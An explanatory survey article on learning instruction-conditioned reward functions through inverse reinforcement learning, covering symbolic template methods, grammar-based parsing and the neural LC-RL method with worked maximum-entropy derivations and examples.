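# Inverse reinforcement learning from paired language instructions and demonstrations

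## Learning a reward from instructions and examples of carrying them out

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a simulated character, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number for each step of the agent's behaviour, and somebody normally has to write the function that computes it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead observes an expert's behaviour and infers the reward that the expert appears to be maximising.

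Since the mid-2010s, several research groups have added language to inverse reinforcement learning. They use instructions paired with examples of carrying them out to learn an instruction-conditioned reward, a function that scores a state or action by how well it serves a given instruction. An agent can then use this function to train or plan, including for instructions and places absent from the data. In *Bridging Language and Action*, a survey of robot manipulation, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) class this approach as using language to evaluate states. They distinguish it from the more direct design, in which the instruction is an input to the rule that picks the robot's actions.

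### One command, several houses

In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) consider a robot told to "go to the fruit bowl". In one house the robot might have to go down the hall and turn left, and in another cross the living room and turn right. A model that maps the command directly to actions has to produce a new plan for every house, whereas a fruit-bowl detector running on the robot's camera images would serve as a reward in all of them.

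Fu, Korattikara and colleagues illustrate the case on the paper's project page with a simple example of two mazes and the command "go to the green star". The same reward function applies in both mazes, but a robot that repeats its moves from one maze in the other runs into a wall. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues similarly separate what an instruction requires from how to do it, and hypothesise that knowledge of the "what" generalises better.

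Because this method learns a reward rather than actions, the agent still has to find a route in each new house, by planning or by trial and error. Fu and colleagues concede that a model outputting actions directly may be preferable when there isn't time to run reinforcement learning in the new place or it would be unsafe.

### The vocabulary and the learning problem

The simulated houses of Fu and colleagues give each of the standard terms a concrete meaning.

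- The state s is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next: here the robot's square on a grid, the direction it faces, and where the movable object is.
- The observation o is what the robot's sensors deliver in that state, here four small images, one for each compass direction.
- An action a is one of the robot's options at each step: move forward a square, turn left, turn right, or pick up or drop an object.
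- The dynamics are the rule by which actions change the state. Walls belong to the dynamics, since they decide where a forward step leads.
- A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, here also given the instruction ℓ.

A run of states and actions is a trajectory τ, and a demonstration is a trajectory in which an expert carries out an instruction. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

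R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀, ℓ) + γ r(s₁, a₁, ℓ) + γ² r(s₂, a₂, ℓ) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. From here on, "environment" means the states, actions and dynamics without any reward.

The training data are triples (Eᵢ, ℓᵢ, τᵢ), each containing an environment, an instruction, and a demonstration of that instruction in that environment. Some datasets replace the demonstration with a single state gᵢ in which someone has fulfilled the instruction. The data contain no rewards. The learner has to find one reward function r(s, a, ℓ), with parameters shared across all examples, that rates every demonstration as good behaviour for its own instruction, or every gᵢ as a state worth reaching. The learned function succeeds if an agent that maximises it does what a person would want when the instruction, the environment, or both are new.

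A reward shared across houses cannot be defined on grid squares, because square (3, 7) may be a kitchen in one house and a wall in another. Fu and colleagues therefore compute the reward from the observation, r(o, a, ℓ), and require all houses to share the same kind of images and the same actions. They start from a formulation in which each task has an arbitrary identifier, and replace the identifier with the instruction. This gives the method a chance on new tasks, because a new instruction such as "move the pan to the bathroom" shares words with commands from the training data, while an unfamiliar identifier carries no information.

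### Why not write the reward by hand

In a simulator that stores the position of every object, a programmer could write the reward for "go to the fruit bowl" in a few lines. The reward is harder to write for "build an L-like shape from red blocks", a command used by Bahdanau and colleagues. The L can be anywhere on the grid, in any orientation, and any blue blocks are irrelevant, so a hand-written reward has to accept all of these arrangements and reject everything else. Their block-building task has only 36 instructions, but they count about 390 million correct end states.

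To program a reward, someone has to decide exactly what even plain spatial words mean. If two blocks sit at diagonally opposite corners of the grid, the higher one may or may not count as "above" the lower one, depending on whether they have to share a column. For the task in which they did program a reward, Bahdanau and colleagues defined "above" as the square immediately above. The programmer is effectively writing an interpreter for the whole instruction language, and for unrestricted English that would require solving language understanding first. Bahdanau and colleagues claim only that programming rewards for their own toy tasks is laborious and scales badly, not that it is impossible. Examples scale better because people can recognise an L, or label a picture of one, without being able to state the rule.

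### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

One difficulty in inferring a reward from behaviour is that many different rewards can make the same policy optimal. Researchers have known this from the start, and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out to characterise the full set of such rewards.

Suppose the only way from a hall to a bedroom is through a kitchen. A person starts in the hall, walks through the kitchen into the bedroom and stays there for good. Each time step spent in a place earns that place's reward, which is 0 for the hall and 1 for the bedroom, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The kitchen's reward is unknown and has to be inferred from what the person does.

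A kitchen reward of 0 fits the walk, since the kitchen may simply be on the way, and 0.5 fits because the bedroom is still the better place to end up. The walk is optimal for any kitchen reward from −9 to 1. Above 1, the person would do better to stay in the kitchen, and below −9, a single step there would lose more reward than the whole stay in the bedroom gains. A reward of 1 everywhere, including the hall, also fits, because then all walks are equally good.

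The kitchen example simplifies one from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), which sorts the ambiguity into three kinds. The first is a constant reward, which makes all behaviour optimal, so observing behaviour can never rule it out. The second comes from multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding the same amount everywhere, which changes the units but doesn't affect behaviour in any environment. Amin and Singh regard both kinds as mostly a matter of representation. The kitchen example is of the third kind, where two rewards lead to the same behaviour in this environment but would lead to different behaviour in another.

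More environments can reduce that last kind of ambiguity. Suppose the bedroom door is locked. If the person now goes to sit in the kitchen, the kitchen cannot be worth less than 0, and if they stay in the hall, it cannot be worth more than 0. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose the dynamics freely can determine the reward to any desired precision, up to units, in a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically with the number of states. They call that degree of control unrealistic, and also tested a more limited experimenter, who could only add walls to a 10 by 10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best estimate they got from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that behaviour in a single task cannot distinguish the true reward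 from an infinite set of others.

Instruction data are somewhat more useful for identifying a reward than demonstrations in a single maze, because the same words recur in many houses. But nobody chose those houses for how much they would reveal about the reward.

All of this assumes an expert who never makes a mistake. Several of the methods for language assume instead that the expert takes better actions more often than worse ones, in a precise sense that goes by the name of the maximum-entropy model. How often the expert takes each action then carries information too. A constant reward no longer fits a purposeful walk, for instance, since it would make all actions equally likely. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, sets out what ambiguity is left, a result that econometricians reached first. In a given environment, two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same behaviour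 exactly when some function Φ of the state satisfies

r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over where action a may lead. Φ can be any bounded function at all. Its contributions cancel along a trajectory: each step subtracts γΦ(s′) and the following step adds it back, so that only Φ of the starting state survives, and no action can change that.

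The average over s′ depends on the dynamics, so the extra terms may no longer cancel when r₁ and r₂ are used in a house with different walls. The robot can then go to different places depending on which reward it uses, even though the two were interchangeable in the first house.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a strong version of the usual argument for learning rewards: even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, probably makes a learned policy unusable, while the reward still transfers. This holds for the expert's actual reward, but many other rewards can fit the same demonstrations, so whether the learned one transfers has to be checked.

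### Two ways in which the data differ

Some datasets contain full demonstrations and others contain only goal states. Fu and colleagues use ten demonstrations per task, all computed from the optimal policy rather than recorded from people. Bahdanau and colleagues use goal states, pairing each instruction with a finished arrangement of blocks but no record of how it was built. Goal states are easier to collect, since a labelled photograph is enough and the person who made the arrangement need not have the same body or set of actions as the robot. However, behavioural cloning cannot use them, because it learns by predicting the expert's actions. Goal states also cannot show how a task should be done, such as keeping off the carpet on the way to the fruit bowl.

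The instructions also differ in whether they specify a goal or a route. "Go to the cup" and "move the cup to the bed" give a goal and leave the robot to choose the route, while "turn left, walk down the hallway, go through the door" gives the route itself. Fu and colleagues deliberately left out route instructions on the grounds that they remove the planning from the problem. *Learning to Parse Natural Language Commands* instead translates route instructions into sequences of actions for a robot moving through an unfamiliar building.

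A route instruction names most of the actions the robot should take, so it suits a model that outputs actions. It poorly suits a reward on single states, because whether the robot should be rewarded for standing at the door depends on whether it has already walked down the hallway. The state would have to include a record of how much of the instruction the robot has completed. A comparison of reward learning and cloning on goal commands is therefore weak evidence about which works better on route instructions, and vice versa.

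### The rival methods and what divides them

In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) define a class of symbolic rewards by hand and infer which one fits the command and the demonstration. Fu and colleagues fit a neural network reward by maximum-entropy IRL, which raises the reward for what the expert did and lowers it for what the best policy under the current reward would do. Bahdanau and colleagues train a classifier, called a discriminator, to distinguish the expert's examples from the agent's own states, and turn its output into the reward. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to predict the expert's actions from states and instructions, without a reward.

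These methods differ in how they answer four questions. The first is where negative examples come from, since every pair in the data is a success and a function that gave all states a high score would fit the data perfectly. The second is whether the learned reward still leads to the right behaviour in a new house, where the dynamics change. The third is whether learning a reward improves on cloning enough to justify the extra work, which requires comparing the two on the same data. The fourth is whether the data identify what the person meant. If the fruit bowl stood on the kitchen table in every training house, the demonstrations of "go to the fruit bowl" fit a reward for reaching the kitchen table equally well.

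## Choosing a symbolic reward that fits the command and the demonstration

In the symbolic approach, a designer first writes a vocabulary of predicates by hand. Predicates are true-or-false tests on objects, such as whether a particular chair is in a particular room. A combination of predicates defines a goal, and the reward is 1 when the goal holds and 0 otherwise. The learner only has to work out which combination a command refers to. The result is a short logical expression that a person can read and a planner can use in any house where the robot can evaluate the predicates.

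MacGlashan and colleagues learn such rewards from commands paired with demonstrations. They report that the learned model worked in new environments and on a robot whose actions differed from those used in training. The model can transfer to a different robot because a reward for having the chair in the red room doesn't depend on how the robot moves.

### Listing the candidate rewards

The underlying task model goes back to *Translating English to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2014), which tested it with two language models on commands from a user study. In *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues explain the task model using a simulated house with a red, a green and a blue room, and one yellow and one blue chair.

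The state of this house is a list of objects. Each object belongs to a class and has the attributes of that class: a room has boundaries and a colour, while a chair has a position, a colour and a shape. The designer also supplies task templates, which are rewards with blanks in them. One template covers moving an object to a room:

R(s, a, s′) = 1 if blockInRoom(?o, ?r) is true in s′, and 0 otherwise.

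Here s′ is the state after the action, ?o stands for any movable object and ?r for any room. Two chairs and three rooms give six ways to fill in ?o and ?r. A template for sending the robot to a room adds three more, so this house has nine candidate rewards.

A filled-in template refers to one specific chair and one specific room, which is useless in a house with other furniture. The system therefore attaches descriptions to the blanks. "Take the yellow chair to the red room" should lead to

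blockInRoom(?o, ?r) ∧ isYellow(?o) ∧ isRed(?r),

where ∧ means "and". In a new house, the robot looks for objects that fit the descriptions and plans a route for those.

### Scoring the candidates

Inverse reinforcement learning chooses among the candidates. Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions*, an early version of this work, compute the optimal behaviour for each candidate reward and then calculate how probable the demonstration would be from an expert with that reward. They allow for an imperfect expert by assuming a Boltzmann policy. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formula:

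π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′)).

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. A higher β means an expert who makes fewer mistakes. The candidate's score is the product of these probabilities over all the demonstrated actions.

In the simulated house the robot moves furniture by pushing it, so it has to get behind a chair first. Suppose the robot is three steps from the red room, and the demonstrator first steers it one step away from the room to get behind the yellow chair. If the goal were only to have the robot in the red room, then with a discount factor of 0.9 a step towards the room would have a return of 0.9² = 0.81, and a step away 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. With a β of 10, an expert with that goal would be about 4.7 times as likely to step towards the room as away from it. If the goal is to have the yellow chair in the red room, stepping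 away is the best move. A few steps like this leave little doubt about which of the two goals the demonstrator had.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also planned for cases where the system has no suitable template yet. IRL would put weights on individual predicates, and the system would build a new template from those with the highest weights. In their illustration for "Push the star into the green room", the star being in the room gets a weight of 1.91, the robot touching the star 1.12 and the robot being in the room 0.80. They had not finished implementing this part, and their experiments used a much simpler version.

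### Linking words to predicates

Each demonstration now comes with a set of weighted guesses about what its command meant. In *commandsToTasks*, the notes to the public code, jmacglashan describes each training example for the language model as a command, a template with descriptions, and the probability that the two belong together.

The language model is IBM Model 2, a statistical translation model from the early 1990s. The system writes the template and its descriptions as a string of symbols, "blockInRoom block room isYellow block isRed room", and treats this string as a sentence in a foreign language. The model has a probability for each pairing of a symbol with an English word and for each pairing of positions in the two sentences. Training alternates between estimating which symbol produced which word and updating the probabilities, and each guess counts in proportion to its weight.

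When a new command ℓ arrives in state s, the probability that the person means the filled-in task t is

Pr(t | ℓ, s) ∝ Pr(t | s) Σₘ Pr(m | t, s) Pr(ℓ | m),

where m runs over the symbol strings that correctly describe the objects in t. Pr(t | s) treats all templates as equally likely in advance, and likewise all ways of filling in a given template.

For "take the yellow chair to the red room", a demonstration shows that the command is about moving an object, not just about where the robot should go. It also rules out descriptions such as isBlue for the object and isGreen for the room, because the chosen object isn't blue and the chosen room isn't green. It cannot show whether "yellow" or "chair" refers to the colour, since the object is both yellow and a chair. To learn that, the learner needs other commands, such as one about a blue chair or a yellow bag.

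MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues chose their training commands with this in mind. Four commands sent the robot to rooms of different colours, and three had it move a blue chair, a purple bag and a yellow bag. A trainer rewarded or punished the robot's moves instead of giving demonstrations, but the task and language models were the same. The robot then interpreted all five test commands correctly in a new layout, including commands about a purple chair and a blue bag, which it had never moved. The strongest English match for the symbol shapeBag was "bag" (probability 0.32), and for agentInRoom it was "go" (0.51). These results are encouraging for seven training commands, but there were only five test commands, and the only trainer was one of the researchers.

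Word order matters, but the simplified system of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used only information about which words occurred in a command. They trained it on six sentences, three about taking a star to the green room and three about going there. It correctly interpreted "Go to green room", rating those words almost 480 times as probable under the right task as under the other. Given "Go with the star to green", it still favored going to the room without the star, by a factor of about 25. The researchers attribute this error to the word "go", which the system associated with the simpler task regardless of the rest of the sentence.

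According to jmacglashan, the later system is about 85% accurate on commands collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. The model was trained on those same commands, so the figure doesn't show how well the system handles new ones.

The approach also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to plan for every candidate. According to jmacglashan, IRL is often the bottleneck in these experiments. With just the two templates above, a house with ten movable objects and ten rooms has 110 candidates. MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues expect planning for every candidate to become intractable as environments grow.

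### Parsing a command without planning during training

*Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision* (Williams, Gopalan and colleagues) removes planning from training and replaces the fixed templates with a grammar, so the system can build rewards from parts. It describes the 2015 system as needing complete reward functions as labels, although MacGlashan and colleagues say their system learned from demonstrations. A clearer difference is that the grammar can handle one description inside another, as in "go to the room that the block is in".

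Their rewards are expressions in lambda calculus, a notation for functions. The function λx.block(x) takes an object x and returns true if it is a block. An adjective adds a condition, so "green block" becomes λx.green(x) ∧ block(x). "The" searches for the object that satisfies a description, and it does so in the state where the person gave the command. "Biggest" picks the largest object that fits. Four relations connect objects: in, near, to the left of and to the right of. "Go to the green room" then becomes

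in(the(λx.agent(x)), the(λy.green(y) ∧ room(y))),

which is true in any state where the robot is in the green room. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching such a state.

A combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) assembles these expressions. Its dictionary gives each word a meaning and a grammatical category, and the category determines which neighbouring phrases the word can combine with. "Green" combines with "room", "the" combines with the result, and "go to" takes the whole phrase as its destination. Most sentences have several possible parses, so the parser scores each one with a weighted sum of its features and returns the highest-scoring one. Williams and colleagues provide a small initial dictionary of nouns, adjectives and phrases such as "move to". During training, the system proposes new entries by pairing words in the commands with meanings it already has.

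Instead of a full demonstration, the training data contain the state before the robot carried out the command and the state afterwards. An expression y passes the check if

y(before) = false and y(after) = true

for every pair of states that accompanies the command. The system discards proposed dictionary entries whose parses fail, and adjusts the weights to favour parses that pass. The "before" state effectively provides a negative example, since it prevents the parser from settling on a goal that is always true.

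Williams and colleagues generated five pairs of states for each of 23 tasks in a simulator with three rooms. They showed Mechanical Turk workers three of a task's pairs and asked for one command that would fit all three. Of the 2,211 commands they collected, they removed 174 that were wrong or too vague, trained on 1,619 of the rest and tested on 418. The parser reached an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the parser's outputs that are right with the share of commands it parses correctly. When they left the bad commands in, F1 fell to 0.64. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because no parser can find the right goal for a command that doesn't match the pictures. All the commands describe the same 23 tasks, so the scores probably reflect how well the parser handles new wordings more than how well it handles new goals.

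For comparison, they trained a version that ran a planner on every proposed expression. This took so long that they cut the data to 50 training and 20 test commands. Even then, planning 10 steps ahead took about 6.7 hours and planning 20 steps ahead took about 13.2 hours. Their method took 87 seconds, which is hundreds of times faster. Its F1 was 0.72, against 0.667 for both planners, but that gap amounts to about one test command, so the experiment doesn't show that their method is more accurate.

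Looking only at the states before and after discards information. Suppose a worker writes "go near the block" and the robot enters the blue room to reach the block. The expression for "be in the blue room" also passes the check. Two more pairs, with the block in other rooms, would rule it out. When Williams and colleagues trained with two pairs per command instead of three, F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.75, and with one pair it fell to 0.71. A full demonstration could resolve the same ambiguity from a single example if the robot kept going after it entered the blue room, since a robot whose only goal was to be there would have stopped. Using that evidence requires the planner that Williams and colleagues removed. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to resolve such ambiguities.

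### The price of a hand-built vocabulary

All of these systems depend on the designer writing the right predicates. In the work of Williams and colleagues, every predicate is a hand-written program that reads exact object positions from the simulator. For their tests on a real Turtlebot robot, they needed a motion-capture rig to track the robot and the block. A household robot would have to recognise each predicate from its own cameras, and any mistakes would end up in the reward. The reported accuracies are little evidence of how well that would work.

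A missing predicate is harder to notice than a misperceived one because the probabilities in the 2015 approach only compare candidates on the list. If a person wants the chair by the window in the red room, and the vocabulary has no predicate for windows, the system may well conclude with high confidence that any spot in the red room will do.

A reward expression can use the right predicates and still omit part of what the speaker meant. Williams and colleagues told the Turtlebot to "get to the right of the block" and expected it to drive around. Moving the block was more efficient, so the planner chose that instead, which left the robot on the block's right. The expression was a reasonable translation of the command, but it didn't require the block to stay in place.

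Goal-based rewards also cannot express route instructions or commands such as "walk carefully along the river", an example from Williams and colleagues. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* proposes a hybrid that handles both goals and explicit actions.

This work lets the system learn from little data. Williams and colleagues trained a parser for the Turtlebot on six sentences and six pairs of states, covering "go to the green room" and "move next to the block". The robot then carried out "go to the blue room", which was not in the training data. The starting dictionary already contained "blue" and its meaning, though, so the parser only had to learn how to use a colour word in a command. Typically in this approach, people write each predicate once, and the system can then combine it with the others in commands nobody anticipated. That is much less work than programming a separate reward for every command.

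The short list of candidates also removes most of the ambiguity in inferring a reward from behaviour. In the three-room house, a demonstration only has to distinguish between nine rewards. The designer narrows down the goal in this way before the learner sees any data, which helps only if the intended goal is on the list. Vroman describes a reward built from known features as a basic assumption of IRL in general, so early work on language was not unusual in making it.

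Planning against a reward is also useful when actions have uncertain effects. In some versions of the simulated house, doors can lock and the robot can lose objects. When a door locks, a planner can look for another route. A person can also read the reward expression and check it before the robot moves. Someone who asked for "near the block" and saw "in the blue room" would spot the mistake, although the same check would probably not have caught the Turtlebot's plan to move the block.

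These advantages seem worth the programming for a small, stable set of objects and goals. They are less convincing for an ordinary home, where many objects and relations matter and each one needs a reliable detector. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) try to keep the symbolic structure while learning the connection between language and the environment from limited data. Learning the predicates would save the programmer time, but the designer would no longer know exactly what each one tests. A learned detector for "in the kitchen" might respond to the floor tiles, for example. Neural rewards computed from images carry the same risk and also lack a readable expression, but they don't need a list of predicates.

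## Fitting a neural reward by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues' method, language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL), does not use a list of predicates. Its reward r(o, a, ℓ) is a neural network that takes images and a command and returns a number. A system with nine candidate rewards can plan for each one and compare the results, but a network with thousands of weights has too many possible settings for that. LC-RL instead starts from an arbitrary reward and improves it in small steps, using the maximum-entropy model to determine the direction of each step.

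### How probable a demonstration is

The model comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to predict the routes that drivers take. Many probability distributions over routes agree with a set of recorded trips on, say, the average distance driven on each type of road. The principle of maximum entropy selects the distribution that assumes the least beyond that. If actions have certain outcomes, and an instruction ℓ enters through the reward, the distribution is

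p(τ | ℓ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z.

R(τ) is the return, and Z is the sum of exp(R(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′ possible from the same start, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The scale of the reward therefore has the same effect as β in the Boltzmann policy, so multiplying all rewards by ten describes an expert who makes fewer mistakes.

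There is some evidence that the model describes human behavior well. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, fitted it to over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On average, its predicted routes overlapped with the real ones for 78.8% of the distance, against 77.3% for a Boltzmann policy and 72.4% for the quickest route. The lead over the Boltzmann policy is small, but the maximum-entropy model is also easier to fit, because when the reward is a weighted sum of road features, improving the weights step by step cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum.

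A neural reward loses that guarantee. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it also loses the original justification in terms of matching averages, but still seems to work well in practice.

The taxi model used one set of reward weights for all trips, although destinations differed. Its planner received each trip's destination as a place where negative rewards stop. LC-RL also uses one reward function for all tasks, but its network must infer the destination from the command.

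### The gradient

LC-RL looks for the network weights θ that make the demonstrations as probable as possible across the training tasks:

maximise over θ: E_ξ E_τ [log p_θ(τ | ℓ_ξ)].

Here ξ is a task, meaning a house with a command, and E_ξ and E_τ are averages over tasks and over the demonstrations of each task. For a single demonstration,

log p_θ(τ | ℓ) = R_θ(τ) − log Z_θ.

A higher reward along the demonstrated path increases the first term. A higher reward along every path would increase log Z just as much, so the network gains nothing by scoring everything highly. The derivative of log Z is

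∇ log Z = Σ exp(R(τ′)) ∇R(τ′) / Z = Σ p(τ′ | ℓ) ∇R(τ′),

which is the average of ∇R over the trajectories that the current reward makes likely. The return is a sum over states and actions, so the terms can be grouped by how often each state and action occurs. Leaving discounting aside, this gives the update that Fu and colleagues use:

∇ log p = Σ (ρᴰ(s, a) − ρ*(s, a)) ∇r(o(s), a, ℓ),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. ρᴰ is the occupancy in the demonstrations, ρ* is the occupancy of the optimal policy for the current reward, and o(s) is what the robot sees in state s. "Optimal" is meant in the softened, maximum-entropy sense. The update raises the reward where the expert goes more often than the current policy does, and lowers it where the expert goes less often.

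Suppose the robot has to choose once between a kitchen and a bedroom, and both currently have a reward of 0. The model then visits each with probability 0.5. All demonstrations of "go to the fruit bowl" end in the kitchen, so the gradient is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 for the kitchen's reward and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for the bedroom's. After a step of size 1, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of the kitchen is

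e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.73.

The next gradient is only ±0.27, and a second step brings the probability to 0.82. As long as every demonstration goes to the kitchen, the gap between the two rewards keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If only eight of ten demonstrations had gone to the kitchen, the updates would stop once the model assigned the kitchen a probability of 0.8. The kitchen's reward would then be ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than the bedroom's.

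A neural network does not store a separate reward for each room that could be adjusted directly, so the update contains ∇r. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already fitted neural rewards this way, but without language. They computed the difference in visits for each state and passed it back through the network as an error signal, much as in ordinary supervised learning. *Watch This* (2016) applies the same method to path planning in cities, with sensor measurements as the network's input.

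Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the objects in view. The kitchen contains a fruit bowl, cupboards and a lamp, and the bedroom contains a bed and a lamp. In the first update, the error signal raises the weights for the bowl and the cupboards by 0.5 each and lowers the weight for the bed by 0.5. The lamp is in both rooms, so its weight changes by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

So far the bowl and the cupboards have the same weight, though only the bowl matters. In another house the bowl is in the dining room, and the current reward sends the robot to the kitchen cupboards about as often as to the bowl. The demonstrations all lead to the bowl, so the update now raises the bowl's weight and lowers the cupboards'. Training in several houses can separate the two weights this way, as long as the bowl isn't always in the kitchen.

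### One training step

Each step starts by picking a task at random, with its house, command and ten demonstrations. The network computes the reward for every state of the house. Q-iteration then finds the policy for that reward by repeating two calculations until the values settle:

Q(s, a) = r(o(s), a, ℓ) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

The policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Here V(s) is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the Q-values at s, a smooth version of the maximum used in ordinary Q-iteration. For the two rooms after one update, V = log(e^0.5 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.81, so the probability of the kitchen is exp(0.5 − 0.81) ≈ 0.73, the same as before.

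The forward algorithm then computes how often this policy is expected to visit each state. It starts with all the probability on the robot's starting state. At every time step, it divides each state's probability among the states that can follow it, in proportions set by the policy and the dynamics. Summing a state's probability over all time steps gives its expected number of visits. Fu and colleagues allow 30 time steps and four actions, so there are about 10¹⁸ possible action sequences. The forward algorithm computes the exact occupancy in 30 passes over the house without listing them.

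The algorithm then subtracts this occupancy from that of the demonstrations, backpropagates the difference through the network, adjusts the weights, and picks another task.

The formula p ∝ exp(R) needs a correction when actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose a safe path has a return of 8, while a shortcut has a return of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. The obvious extension, multiplying exp(R) by the probability of each outcome, gives the safe path a weight of e⁸ ≈ 2,981 and the shortcut a weight of ½e¹⁰ + ½e⁰ ≈ 11,014. The model would predict that the expert takes the shortcut 79% of the time, although the shortcut's average return is only 5.

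Gleave and Toyer describe this as risk-seeking behaviour. It arises because the formula gives lucky trajectories higher probability, as if the expert could control chance. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced a later version of the model in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. This version conditions each action only on what the expert knows at the time. The two Q-iteration formulas above belong to it. They average over the possible next states before taking the exponential, so the shortcut's probability falls to 1 / (1 + e³), or about 5%. LC-RL uses this causal version.

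### Why the reward takes images instead of states

The reward depends on the images, the action and the command, and only the occupancies in the update depend on the map of the house. Fu and colleagues suggest treating the command as part of the observation that stays fixed for the whole episode, so the usual IRL calculation applies unchanged.

Because of this split, the algorithm needs the dynamics only during training. Computing ρ* requires knowing where each forward step leads and which squares are walls. Once trained, the network can compute a reward from a robot's current images and the command, even in an unmapped house. Fu and colleagues compare this to training a robot in a laboratory, where everything is known, and then using the reward elsewhere. However, finding a route in a new environment by trial and error proved difficult with these rewards.

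The images in their experiments were also easier to use than a camera's, because the simulator labels every pixel with one of 61 classes and the network receives these labels instead of colours. A real robot would need a separate system to produce these labels from its cameras, as it would with hand-written predicates.

### The network

The network has one branch for the command and another for the images. An LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, reads the command one word at a time and condenses it into 32 numbers. The image branch is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture to detect patterns. Its last layer has 32 filters, and global pooling keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the picture. The same convolutional network processes all four compass views and adds the results to get 32 numbers for the whole surroundings, so a bowl to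 the north counts the same as a bowl to the south.

The network then multiplies the two lists of numbers element by element and passes the product through two ordinary layers:

r = FC(e_image ⊙ e_language).

The multiplication lets the command determine which image features matter. If one filter responds to bowls, for example, the encoding of "go to the fruit bowl" can have a large number in that position and the encoding of "go to the bed" a number near zero. Training doesn't force each filter to respond to a single kind of object, but Fu and colleagues report that pooling picked out objects and that the command could change which features counted.

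They chose global pooling and multiplication after comparing several designs. An agent using the reward learned with this design completed 67.3% of the training tasks and 49.7% of new tasks in the same houses. With a fully connected layer in place of the pooling, it completed 53.1% and 38.4%, probably because such a layer has separate weights for every position in the picture and so must learn what a bowl looks like on the left and on the right separately. With pooling, concatenating the two branches' lists instead of multiplying them made little difference, giving 65.8% on the training tasks.

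These results are stronger evidence against the fully connected layer than for pooling, because another design, FiLM, did about as well as pooling. FiLM uses the command to rescale and shift the image features, and its best variant reached 67.0% and 49.1%. The comparison also included performance on the new tasks. If that influenced the choice of design, later results on those tasks are slightly inflated, but results in new houses are not affected.

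Fu and colleagues write the reward as r(o, a, ℓ), but the network they describe doesn't take the action as input, so it effectively scores the robot's surroundings. It also has no input for whether the robot is holding something. For a command such as "move the pan to the living room", it has to infer from the images alone whether the pan has arrived. A common error was rewarding the robot for reaching the right spot without putting the object down.

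### The cost of planning at every update

Every update changes the reward and thus the optimal policy, so the algorithm has to solve a planning problem each time. With reinforcement learning, it would have to train or retrain an agent after every small change to the network, which would take too much computation with over a thousand training tasks. Fu and colleagues avoid this by turning each house into a grid small enough for exact planning.

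To keep the number of states small, each task has only one object that the robot can move, and that object can be in one of two places or in the robot's hands. This multiplies the number of states by three. A house with 200 squares, for instance, has 200 × 4 × 3 = 2,400 states, counting the four directions the robot can face. Ten objects that could each be in either of two places would multiply the number of states by more than a thousand.

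Running the neural network for every state and action took longer than planning with Q-iteration on these grids, even though the computation Q-iteration needs grows with the cube of the number of states. Much of the network's work was repeated, because different states can produce the same images. For example, the robot sees the same thing in the living room whether the cup is in the kitchen or the bathroom. The algorithm therefore stores the result for each set of images and reuses it, which made the reward computation 10 to 100 times faster.

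In the 200-square house, savings of that size can come from states that share the same images. If turning on the spot doesn't change the four compass views, and most squares have no view of the object, the network only has to process a little over 200 sets of images instead of 2,400. States with identical images also have identical gradients ∇r, so for the update the algorithm can add up their occupancy differences and pass the total back through the network once.

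### Why not train a discriminator

Using a discriminator would have made exact planning unnecessary. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Bahdanau and colleagues adapted to instructions, the agent learns to fool the discriminator. Fu and colleagues object that an agent that optimises the discriminator's output again in a new environment is not guaranteed to behave like the expert.

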